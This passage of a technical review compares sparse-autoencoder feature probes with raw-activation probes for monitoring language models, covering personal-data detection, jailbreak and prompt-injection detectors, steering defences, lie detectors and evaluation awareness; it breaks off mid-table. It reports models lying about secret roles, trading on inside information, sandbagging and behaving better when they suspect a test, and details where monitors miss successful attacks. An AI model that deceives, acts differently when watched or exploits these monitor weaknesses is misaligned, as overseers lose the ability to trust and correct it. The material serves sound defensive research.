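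Llama 3.1 8B runs alongside the agent's main model and reads each message. The team trained an SAE with 32,768 features on activations from layer 12, using English and Japanese web text. A classifier uses each token's feature values to label it as one of the four types of personal information or as none. For comparison, the team also trained classifiers on the raw activations. After trying several kinds of classifier, it used a random forest for features and XGBoost for raw activations, both of which combine many decision trees. It also trained attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token.

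On real messages, the feature probe found more of the personal information than any other probe. The raw-activation probe lost much more of its accuracy than the feature probe did when tested on real instead of synthetic data. Attention probes lost less than the raw-activation probe, but still did worse than the feature probe despite extensive tuning.

The article's feature probe reached an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% when the team prompted Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal information. This shows that a model's activations can contain information that a prompt fails to draw out. It doesn't show that features work better than raw activations, because that would require comparing a probe on each. The feature probe was also 10 to 500 times cheaper than prompting larger models that performed about as well, but a raw-activation probe on Llama 3.1 8B would bring the same kind of saving.

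The team also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, on the same task. DeBERTa matched the feature probe when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat it when covering half of them was enough. Goodfire argues that probes are more flexible because adding a category takes only another small classifier, while a fine-tuned model needs more training and may get worse at its old tasks. That is a good reason to use probes if the categories keep changing, but the fine-tuned model looks like the better choice on accuracy for a fixed list of four.

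English was the main exception to the feature probe's lead. On synthetic data, features beat raw activations on Japanese and mixed text, but not on English alone. The three comparisons used different SAEs, and the Japanese one also used a different version of Llama, so they don't isolate the effect of language. In another experiment, the team mislabeled the type of 1% to 50% of the personal information in the training data. Feature probes generally held up better under this mislabeling, even in English, which contradicts the result from the 113 datasets.

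Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, and some of the article's authors work for Rakuten. Outsiders can't repeat the main test because it used private messages. But the article does report the fine-tuned model's results and the English exception, which a firm that only wanted to advertise could have left out.

### Monitoring GPT-4o with limited computing power

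OpenAI researchers found a positive result, with caveats, on a larger model. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested how well probes on a version of GPT-4o detected harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive movie reviews.

The SAE had 512,000 features. For each passage, the researchers took each feature's maximum activation over all tokens, and they kept the 1,000 features with the largest gap between positive and negative examples. They compared a probe on these features with three alternatives: a linear probe on the raw activation at the last token, asking GPT-4o directly, and prompted probing. For prompted probing, they added a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the passage and trained a raw-activation probe on the last token of the longer text. The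 question makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information at that token.

Prompted probing needed the fewest labelled examples. With plenty of examples, feature probes did about as well as prompted probing, and both generally beat the plain raw-activation probe. With enough training data, all the probes could beat asking GPT-4o directly, most clearly at spotting wrong answers.

Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probing if there is computing power to spare while the monitor is running, and feature probes if there isn't. Feature probes save compute only after the SAE has been trained, and training theirs took about 144 billion tokens. The monitor then needs little compute because, with a fixed threshold in place of TopK, it can compute the 1,000 chosen features and ignore the other 511,000. For harassment, 10 features were nearly enough when labels were plentiful.

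Movie reviews were an exception. When labels were scarce, the feature probe did worse than a raw-activation probe on the last token, probably because the last token summed up the reviewer's opinion and the other tokens added noise. Reading features only at the last token helped. The feature probe became competitive with the raw-activation probe when it used the encoder's outputs from before the TopK step. This fits the argument about lost information, since TopK sets all but the largest outputs to zero.

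Feature probes also generalized less reliably to new data. For both harassment and violence, the researchers trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and trained probes on single messages and tested them on conversations. In two of these four cases, feature probes did worse on the new data than raw-activation probes that had done equally well on the original data.

The study does not include a raw-activation probe that learns which tokens to weight, or a fine-tuned model. Tillman and Mossing mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods.

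### Why the studies disagree

The studies gave the feature probe different inputs and compared it with different baselines. The table also includes *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, which found that features were better than raw activations for detecting toxic text in five languages, with an F1 of 0.85–0.90 compared with 0.80–0.85.

| Study | Input to the feature classifier | Main raw-activation rivals | Did features win? |
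|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 16 or 128 features, last token | Five classifiers, last token | No |
| Wu and colleagues | One feature, all tokens | Linear methods, all tokens | No |
| Tillman and Mossing | 1,000 features, maximum over tokens | Linear probe, last token | Mostly, but less reliably on new kinds of data |
| *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* | All features, summed over tokens and reduced to on or off | Linear probe, last token | Yes |
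| Goodfire | Features at each token | Decision trees and attention probes at each token | Yes, except in English |

Pooling explains part of the pattern. In two of the three positive studies, the feature probe used the whole text while the baseline used only the last token. Anthropic's classifier for bioweapons prompts matched raw activations on synthetic data only when its features were pooled. On the 113 datasets, last-token feature probes beat the baselines only 2.2% of the time. Pooling helped feature probes much less when the baselines could also use every token.

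Pooling can't explain Goodfire's result, because both of its probes classified each token separately. The choice of classifier might explain some of it. Decision trees work better on features than on raw activations, as Anthropic found with bioweapons prompts, and Goodfire's main raw-activation probe used decision trees. The attention probes don't have this disadvantage, and they held up better on real messages. They still did worse than the feature probes, so the choice of classifier can't be the whole explanation.

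The effect of using features out of distribution probably also depends on the kind of shift, and features may help with some shifts and hurt with others. Goodfire moved from synthetic to real messages in the same two languages, and a feature that fires on email addresses should work on both sets. Features transfer less well across languages, as the "living room" case showed. In the toxicity study, classifiers trained on English lost 15–20% of their F1 on other languages.

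Goodfire suspects that its smaller dictionary helped, because larger dictionaries split concepts into narrower features. Its dictionary had eight times as many features as the activation had dimensions, compared with about 32 times as many in most earlier studies. The evidence that a smaller dictionary helps is weak. On the 113 datasets, dictionary size made almost no difference, while a higher L0 clearly helped. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that an SAE with 262,000 features was worse at detecting spam than one with 16,000, but the larger SAE also had a lower L0, which could explain the result.

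The number of features used may also help explain the different results. The toxicity study used all of them and found that selecting a few dozen usually gave lower peak scores, but higher and steadier averages when classifiers trained in one language were applied to another. The study also attributes part of its success to recording each feature only as on or off, but this made results worse when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it on their own datasets.

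Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that settling the question would take a comparison that matches the model, the data, the choice of features and the classifier. Until one exists, predictions about a new task should rely more on the study with 113 datasets than on those with one to four tasks.

### Choosing a probe

A linear probe on raw activations should be the default, with validation data used to choose between the last token and a learned weighting of all tokens. If positive examples are scarce, adding negative examples may help more than changing the probe's input. With 1 to 10 spam emails, Tyagi and Heimersheim raised the average AUC of their five best probes by 0.045 by training with 1,750 ordinary emails instead of a balanced set. The extra negatives made no difference with 50 or more spam emails, and they didn't clearly help when the probes were tested on text messages, which they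 hadn't been trained on.

A small fine-tuned model belongs in the comparison if the categories are fixed and labels are plentiful. Prompted probing also belongs there if it is practical for the monitor to run the model on an added question.

A feature probe is worth trying if a suitable SAE already exists, preferably one with a high L0 that was trained on text in the languages the classifier will handle. It should be compared with a raw-activation probe given the same tokens. The final test should use a few hundred labelled examples from the setting where the classifier will run, because validation data from the training set can't show which probe will work better there.

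If the feature probe does better on that test, it is the better choice. If the two do about equally well, the choice depends on whether anyone will review the decisions, because a reviewer can check which features fired and on which tokens. If the feature probe does worse, the raw-activation probe should do the classifying, and the features can still help investigate that probe's mistakes.

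## Detecting jailbreaks and injected instructions

A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. An injected instruction is text that someone plants in an email, a web page or other material the model reads during a task, to make the model do something its user did not ask for. Attackers keep changing their inputs, so a detector has to work on attacks that were not in its training data.

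People use the word "detection" for several different goals here, and the table shows how they come apart.

| Case | Does the user want something harmful? | Is an attack present? | Does it succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses a plain harmful request | Yes | No | No |
| The model refuses the same request inside a jailbreak | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model answers the request inside the jailbreak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
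| The model summarizes an email and ignores an injected instruction | No | Yes | No |
| The model obeys the injected instruction | No | Yes | Yes |

A detector can work well for one of these questions and poorly for another. Prevention is a separate goal, because a defence can stop attacks from succeeding without reporting them.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of harmful intent in prompts. They counted a prompt as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model refused. They expected features to help most on new kinds of data, because a probe limited to a few features should be less likely to learn accidental cues.

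The team used the chat-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training examples. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a collection for testing whether models refuse them, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other collections, including one of prompts that look toxic but are harmless.

The researchers put some of the harmful requests inside jailbreaks, using four in the training data and two others in the out-of-distribution set. They also made harmless look-alikes by keeping the harmful text and adding an instruction to do something innocent with it. In the training data, the model had to count the words in the text or ignore it as one item in a list. In the out-of-distribution set, it had to repeat the text in capitals or suggest synonyms for key words. A detector that reacts only to alarming words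 would fail on these prompts.

| Probe | AUC on familiar kinds of data | AUC out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One feature | Much lower, even on the training set | Lower, though close in some cases after chat fine-tuning |
| About 20 features | Nearly perfect | Clearly lower than raw activations |
| The SAE's reconstruction | 0.002 below raw activations | 0.048 below raw activations |

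Contrary to the team's prediction, the probe with about 20 features transferred worse than the raw-activation probe, although it learned the task almost perfectly.

Smith and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may lack some of the directions needed for that combination. Features may also represent accidental cues as well as they represent the real ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few features would not make it favor the real ones.

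A probe on the SAE's reconstruction can use everything the SAE keeps. Its performance barely dropped on familiar data but fell by 0.048 out of distribution, which suggests that the SAE had dropped information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

In this study, pooling each feature by taking its maximum over the prompt worked only slightly better than reading the single marker token that ends the user's turn. The team suspects that Gemma gathers information about harmfulness at that token. This could explain why Anthropic's classifier for bioweapons prompts gained more from pooling on its synthetic data.

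### Fine-tuning the SAE on chats

Smith and colleagues worried that the comparison was unfair to SAEs. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on that model's activations on web text formatted as user prompts. The training data included none of the model's own replies, so the SAEs might lack features specific to chats.

The team tried training new SAEs entirely on chat data and fine-tuning the existing ones on it. Both methods improved the feature probes by about the same amount, but fine-tuning was faster. It closed about half the gap between the feature probes and the raw-activation probe.

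Fine-tuning improved the reconstruction less, shrinking its out-of-distribution gap by about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. Fine-tuning seems to have made harmful intent easier to find with a few features without restoring most of the missing information.

The researchers tried resetting some of the features before fine-tuning, in case the existing ones could not adapt to new concepts, and adding the probe's own training prompts to the chat data. Neither change made a significant difference to the probes, and resetting features tended to lower the label scores. The researchers recommend taking an SAE trained on ordinary text and fine-tuning it on a modest amount of chat data.

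### False cues and a dispute about the test

Features did help the team find a flaw in its data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to fire on question marks. The researchers then noticed that some harmless prompts were questions, but all the harmful ones were instructions. They also found formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed these cues before the final comparison.

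Without this clean-up, the raw-activation probe would probably have learned the same cues and done worse on new data, so the final scores leave out some of the benefit that features provided. The team doubted it would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone. However, in the 113-dataset comparison, researchers found a similar punctuation cue by running an ordinary probe over unrelated text. Because the flaw was in the data, an SAE for a small open model could also reveal such cues before anyone trains a detector on a larger model that has no SAE.

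Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to the team's conclusion about SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE, with an understandable feature for everything in the activation, might not produce sparse probes that generalize much better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they don't, he argued, that is a limit of interpretability in general rather than a failure of SAEs in particular.

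Neel Nanda, one of the study's authors, replied to Marks that the experiment was only one of several reasons the team changed its mind. Others were failed attempts at different practical tasks, known faults such as absorption, and how hard it had been to find convincing successes. He also defended the test, arguing that if SAEs are supposed to be useful in practice, they should be useful for something as important as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a result slightly below the raw-activation probe, but thought that a large gap "implies failure to find the right concepts", either because harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or because the SAEs are bad.

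Marks has a good point about probes limited to a few features, which could have failed because of that limit. But the probe on the reconstruction had no such limit and still did worse out of distribution, which counts against the SAEs the team used.

Marks would consider it a fair test if people instead used their understanding of features to choose which ones a classifier may use. The 113-dataset study came close to this by having a language model rank features by relevance, but the gains were small.

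A reader of Smith and colleagues' post raised another possibility. A feature might match the model's own concept of harm, which differs slightly from the labellers' concept. The probe would then score badly even though the feature described the model accurately. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, because a feature that reflects the model's own concept should predict this well.

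### Steering selected features against jailbreaks

Features have worked better for changing a model's behavior under attack. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) looked for features whose values change when a harmful request is placed inside a jailbreak.

They paired each plain request with a prompt containing the same words inside a jailbreak. For each feature, they averaged its values over the request's tokens in each prompt and took the difference between the two averages. They dropped features that changed in more than 95% of pairs, since these probably reflected formatting, and from the rest kept those with a statistically reliable shift in one direction. They ranked these features by the size of their typical shift relative to how much the shift varied.

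To defend the model, they moved the top features back toward their values in the plain request. Let Δᵢ be the average value of feature *i* in the plain requests minus its average in the jailbreaks, and let α be a strength that the user picks. If S is the set of chosen features, the edited activation is

x′ = x + α × (the sum of Δᵢdᵢ over all features *i* in S)

The part added to x is the same for every token and prompt, so the team could calculate it once and run the model without the SAE. With the SAE in place, the edit took 13 to 29 times as long.

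The researchers tested four chat models on 12 fixed jailbreaks, using only five of the jailbreaks to choose the features. The table gives safety scores, where 100 means the answers contained nothing harmful. For the two steering methods, it shows the best score among settings that lowered general knowledge, instruction-following or fluency scores by no more than 10 points.

| Model | No defence | Steering features | Steering raw activations | Safety reminder in the prompt | Moderation filter on prompts |
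|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 | 78.9 |

Steering with SAE features beat the equivalent method for raw activations on every model, though only narrowly on Gemma 2 9B. This is a success for SAEs because both methods add a fixed vector at the same layer, and SAEs produced the better one. SAE steering also worked on jailbreaks that rewrite the whole request, although the team had chosen the features using only jailbreaks that leave the request intact.

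Simpler defences were competitive with steering. A reminder to behave responsibly did better than steering on Llama and barely reduced general ability. OpenAI's moderation filter did better on all four models, but the team did not count the harmless prompts that a filter would block, so the comparison is biased in its favour. On Qwen, a method that trains the model to resist disturbances to its activations reached 79.5. It reduced general ability less than steering did but used about twice as much training data.

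Steering compared better with the filter against an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt until it works. Llama's safety score was 17.3 without a defence. At settings that lowered any one measure by no more than 25 points, steering features raised the score to 66.7, steering raw activations to 18.3, and the filter to 36.0. Steering features also beat the filter on two of the other three models at this limit, but a loss of up to 25 points would be hard to accept in an ordinary product.

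The largest drop was in instruction following, where the four models lost 7 to 9 points at the 10-point limit. General knowledge hardly changed. Making a model less likely to follow a jailbreak apparently also makes it less likely to follow other detailed directions.

The team deliberately ignored labels when choosing features, and the chosen features were hard to interpret. For Llama, the highest-ranked feature had a label about freedom of speech and assembly, the second fired on no pattern the team could identify, and the third had a label about musicians. All of the top 25 had lower values inside jailbreaks, and only six ever fired there on the training examples. This suggests that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that the plain request activates. Effective steering often needed tens or hundreds of features.

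### Routing activations through an SAE

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried an even simpler defence. They replaced the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction of it and ran the rest of the model on the result, without choosing, labelling or editing any features.

They tested this on six models against attacks that search for a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. The attacker could see inside the model, including the SAE. The median success rate fell from 55.0% to 19.05% for an attack that uses the model's gradients to guide the search, and from 19.35% to 9.7% for one that searches without gradients.

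Their explanation is that the SAE acts as a bottleneck. An attack string has to push the activation toward compliance, and reconstructing the activation from a limited number of features removes part of that push. The bottleneck also makes an effective string harder to find. In tests on Llama 8B, the search ended with a 31% higher loss, so the strings it found came less close to producing the harmful answer.

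The effect of sparsity fits this explanation. On Gemma 2 9B, the researchers took strings made for the ordinary model and tested them on versions with SAEs of different sparsity. The strings worked 0.9% of the time with the sparsest SAE (L0 of 11) and 21.2% of the time with an L0 of 310.

This defence does not depend on what any feature means, so shuffling or deleting the labels would not change the success rates. The SAE also does not classify prompts or raise alerts. The fall from 55% to 19% is therefore evidence about preventing jailbreaks, and it does not show that features detect them better than a raw-activation probe. Repeating the test with a frozen random SAE or another lossy compression would help show whether the learned features matter at all.

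Losing this information also let some harmful requests succeed without any attack string. The rate was 12.2% with the SAE at layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B and 23.9% with one at layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma, an SAE at layer 35 let 51.4% of the transferred attack strings through. Middle layers gave a better balance between these two kinds of failure.

Results were also weaker for ready-made jailbreak prompts, which are written without access to the model's internals. Their average success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one automatic judge, but only from 44.8% to 41.4% according to another, a drop within the margin of error.

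Saiyed and colleagues compared the features that were most active on attack strings made for different models. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list. The overlap averaged 0.36 between attack strings and 0.09 between attack strings and random text. A detector might be able to use the shared features, but the study did not measure how often ordinary prompts also activate them.

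### Injected instructions that work and those that fail

For injected instructions, a security team may care more about whether the model obeys than about whether an instruction is present. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five methods that use a model's internal state. None of the five uses SAE features:

- PIShield is a linear probe on the last token of the prompt, trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones.
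- The exposure probe is also linear. It reads the state just before the model responds and estimates whether the model has encountered an injection.
- Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction.
- The role-confusion method measures how much the planted text resembles a trusted system message inside the model.
- J-Lens translates activations into words that the model may be about to use, and a probe looks for words related to attacks.

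The researchers ran 2,000 attacks on each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Another language model judged that 800 of Qwen's responses and 569 of Gemma's had followed the planted instruction. The table gives the AUC for separating each group of attacks from the same 1,000 harmless inputs.

| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
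| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting attacks that failed, and the other three were better at detecting attacks that worked. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection is easy for the model to recognize and therefore easy to reject. A subtle one may leave a weaker trace of recognition but influence the response more.

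A detector's overall score can hide poor performance on successful attacks. PIShield had the highest overall AUC on Gemma, at 0.935. On Qwen, its overall AUC was 0.793, but its AUC on successful attacks was only 0.637. A team that chose a detector by its overall score could therefore miss the attacks that do damage.

The successful and failed attacks also differed in wording, length and type, which could explain some of the gaps. To get enough successes, the researchers replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked, all built with the same recipe. These make up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma, so a method might partly be responding to the recipe. They make up only 53 of the 800 on Qwen, where the same three methods favored successful attacks, so the recipe can't be the whole explanation. The study also adapted some of the methods to a single prompt format, which may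 have affected their performance.

Recognizing an injection does not guarantee that a model will resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite an earlier study of Qwen3-8B covering 634 cases in which the exposure probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognized the risk but took no defensive action.

A study called BASIS trained one probe to detect injections and another to predict which attacks would succeed. The first detected injections perfectly, but its AUC for predicting success was only 0.707, while the second averaged 0.953. A probe meant to predict success, including one that uses sparse autoencoder features, should therefore be trained on examples labelled by whether the attack succeeded.

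### Features that remember an injection

An agent may read a planted instruction and act on it hundreds of tokens later. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, built an SAE whose features can carry information forward. An ordinary SAE processes each token separately. In theirs, each feature also has a running state that mixes its previous state with its new value:

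hᵢ(t) = λᵢ hᵢ(t − 1) + (1 − λᵢ) aᵢ(t)

Here aᵢ(t) is the value the encoder computes for feature *i* at token *t*, and hᵢ(t) is the state the decoder uses. λᵢ is a number between 0 and 0.999 that is learned during training. If a feature with λᵢ = 0.99 stops firing, 37% of its state remains after 100 tokens. With λᵢ = 0.5, only 0.1% remains after 10 tokens.

The researchers recorded transcripts of an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B and had a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, read them as a monitor. Some transcripts contained an injected instruction. The researchers used only failed attacks so that a probe would have to detect the injection itself rather than the agent's bad actions.

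Researchers trained a linear probe on the last token of the untrusted text and applied it, without retraining, to tokens up to 350 positions later. Ordinary SAE features and fast-fading ones gave the strongest signal at the injected text, but their accuracy fell toward chance after it. The slowest-fading 1% of features gave a clearer signal at longer distances. Adding a direction built from these features also had the largest effect on whether the monitor reported an injection when asked.

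Slow features have this memory, but they are harder to label than fast ones. On Gemma 2 2B, their average label score was 0.79, compared with 0.89 for fast features. A simpler monitor could run an ordinary probe at the end of each piece of untrusted text and store the score, which would not fade. Slow features would be more useful if they could show that an injection still affects the agent, but Luo and colleagues studied a separate monitor and did not test the agent's actions.

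### Sorting a hundred attacks from ten thousand alerts

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If 100 of a million prompts are attacks, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other prompts will flag 99 attacks and 9,999 other prompts.

| | Prompts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 99 |
| Other prompts | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

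Fewer than 1 in 100 alerts is a real attack. At one minute per alert, reviewing them all would take 168 hours. In general, if π is the share of prompts that are attacks, *t* the share of attacks caught and *f* the share of other prompts flagged, then the share of alerts that are real is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

For half of the alerts to be real in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

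Even a probe with a high AUC can score many harmless prompts above an attack when a service handles a lot of traffic. Smith and colleagues' raw-activation probe had an AUC of 0.999 out of distribution, which means that, on average, an attack scored higher than 99.9% of the harmless prompts. If the probe worked as well on real traffic, a service with 999,900 harmless prompts would still have about 1,000 that scored above an average attack.

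Reading features as a second check could shorten the queue. If it allowed a reviewer to dismiss 90% of the false alarms and keep 90% of the real attacks, about 89 attacks would remain among 1,089 alerts. Real attacks would then make up 8% of the queue instead of 1%, but the reviewer would wrongly dismiss about ten of them. These rates are hypothetical, and none of the studies above measured how well feature readings sort alerts. Features also come from the same activations as the probe's score, so they may repeat many of its mistakes.

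Features seem most promising for sorting alerts into groups. If 3,000 alerts share a strongly active feature for security training material, a reviewer can read a sample to check whether most of them are false alarms with the same cause. The question-mark cue in the harmful-intent study was a similar case, in which one feature revealed a fault that affected many examples. Dismissing the whole group would still be risky, because a real attack can contain the same material.

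Explaining a single alert is harder. Kumar and Ahuja studied a jailbreak that told Llama it was in a "Developer Mode" and got it to answer a question about acquiring firearms illegally. Restoring the refusal required changing only two features at a middle layer, strengthening one that fires on harmful requests and weakening one that fires on harmless requests for code. The jailbreak may therefore have worked partly by making the request look like ordinary programming.

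An explanation like this would be useful to a reviewer, but the method needs a plain version of the same request that the model refuses. Someone would have to write that version, since a real alert doesn't include one. The method also explains only jailbreaks that have already worked, and its early-layer results are easy to misread.

The reviewer can also read the prompt or ask another language model to summarize it. A test could give reviewers the same alerts with either the prompt alone, a summary or a list of features, and compare their speed and mistakes. It should include attacks written by people who know about the feature list, since inputs can disturb feature readings.

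## Detecting deception and awareness of being tested

People can label harmful requests by reading the prompts, but the text may not show whether a model is lying. "I have no hidden goal" can be honest from one model and a lie from another. Test awareness is similar, because researchers know which prompts come from a test but not whether the model has noticed. In both cases, they need experiments to find out what the model believes before they can train or check a detector.

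Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, leave intent aside and look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence about belief:

- The conversation contains the fact, for example in the output of a tool the model has just used.
- The model gives a different answer when researchers remove whatever was pushing it to lie.
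- The model's training required it to learn the fact. Researchers can arrange this by training a model to have a secret goal.

Most training data relies on facts in the conversation to identify lies, because the same labels then work for any competent model. But a careful reader could catch those lies without a probe. A probe would be most useful when the transcript doesn't reveal the lie, and in those cases researchers have to establish the truth separately for each model.

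### Lie detectors built on features

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) introduces DolusChat, a collection of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app's log shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer denies that anything unusual has happened.

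Cundy and Gleave's main detector was a linear probe on the last token's activation in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared it with a linear probe on SAE features. With 3,250 labelled examples, the raw-activation probe had an AUC of 0.993 and the feature probe 0.903. The feature probe therefore ranked a truthful answer as more deceptive than a lie about 14 times as often as the raw-activation probe did. Cundy and Gleave thought features might help when labels were scarce, but the raw-activation probe was also much better with 300 examples.

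This result is better evidence about feature labels than about SAEs. The feature probe could use only 1,598 features, which the researchers picked by searching the labels for keywords such as "honest", "fraud" and "trust". Many keywords were fragments, such as "fabricat", so a search for "lying" may also have matched "underlying" and "applying". The list also included words only loosely related to deception, such as "juggle" and "twist". The probe took each feature's maximum, minimum and mean over the answer, which gave it 4,794 inputs, more than the 4,096 numbers in the raw activation. Too few inputs therefore can't explain why it did worse, but the keyword search may have left out the most useful features.

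The test was also easier than detecting when a model is itself lying. Llama processed answers written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the raw-activation probe relied partly on the answers' wording. It assigned a probability of deception above 0.999 to lies in Russian and in verse, but only 0.07 to a handwritten lie full of words that were common in the truthful answers, such as "unfortunately".

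*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) makes a fairer comparison. It uses the same layer of Gemma-2-27B and the same 1,000 DolusChat examples for both kinds of probe, and does not filter the features by label. It then tests the probes on four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies generated by open models. The table gives the AUC of the logistic regression probes.

| What the model lies about | Raw activations | Features |
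|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| The answer to a hazardous science question | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Features gave no clear advantage, and neither probe worked well. In the last row, both probes tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The activations and features did contain at least some information about deception, because new probes trained on each test set's own examples, with a follow-up question about deception, reached 0.61 to 0.92 on raw activations and nearly the same on features. The original probes had learned a rule from DolusChat that did not carry over to other lies.

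Written descriptions can help with this problem. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a raw-activation probe on lies that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct told while playing a role. The probe's AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). They split the activations into 100 principal components. A language model described each component from the examples at its two extremes and rated how well that component should transfer to other kinds of deception.

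Limiting a probe to the 19 best-rated components raised one result from 0.706 to 0.881 and the other from 0.606 to 0.662. The components are not SAE features, and the study covers only one model and one training set. But it used descriptions better than a keyword search does, because the language model judged whether each contrast was general, and the probe then weighted the components using labelled lies.

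### Features labelled "deception" in a game

Another way to test labels is to watch the labelled features while a model lies. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) wrote the transcript of a party game with secret roles. The model plays the Fascist Leader, who wins if elected president. Just before the vote, the other players ask the model directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. All 38 models lied at least once, although the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30.

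The team then looked at Gemma Scope features whose automatic labels mentioned deception. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably. The team also used an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to adjust more than 100 features related to deception, but the model kept lying about its role even at the lowest setting. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method worked for at least some topics.

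DeLeeuw and colleagues offer two explanations. The automatic feature labels may be wrong, or strategic lying may come from computations spread over many features, so that no single feature reveals or controls it. The game's results are consistent with both. If the labels are the problem, a search that ignores them should find a single feature that separates lies from honest answers, whereas if the computation is spread out, only a combination of features should separate them.

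A third possible explanation is that the model represents its bluffing as playing a part, because the prompt begins by telling it to play ruthlessly and that winning is its only concern. A feature for real deception could then be inactive even if it works correctly. The failed steering is also weaker evidence than it seems, because turning down a feature that is already inactive may change very little. The experiment had no honest answers from the same game for comparison, so the secrecy feature may have been responding only to the secret roles.

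The study had a more positive result with 149 prompts that tempt a Llama model to trade on inside information. Plots of the feature values, made without labels, separated the answers in which the model made the trade from those in which it refused. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe this as separating deceptive from compliant responses, but a model can make an illegal trade without lying about it.

The features that differed most concerned quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. An answer that places an order contains trade data and a refusal usually doesn't, so the features may have separated the answers by their format. With about 65,000 features and so few prompts, some large differences would appear by chance, and the study doesn't report a score on new prompts. The study shows that feature values can differ between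 two kinds of answer, which is far from enough to build a lie detector.

### Looking for test awareness in a small model

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that telling 35 open models that a grader would assess the response reduced their average compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2%.

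Much of what looks like test awareness is sensitivity to format, because test questions often look different from ordinary chats. To separate the two, Nayan and colleagues used prompts that included tests written as casual messages and ordinary requests written like benchmark questions. When they asked the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B to identify tests, its AUC was 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but 0.508, about chance, on these prompts.

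They also ran a small SAE experiment on the chat-tuned Gemma-3-1B. Their probe direction was the difference between the model's mean activations on test prompts and on ordinary ones. No SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.198 with that direction. Most of the features whose average values differed most between the two groups seemed to track formatting. The table shows two features that were, on average, more active on test prompts.

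| Format | Purpose | Feature 547 | Feature 15800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Test | 1.6 | 12.3 |
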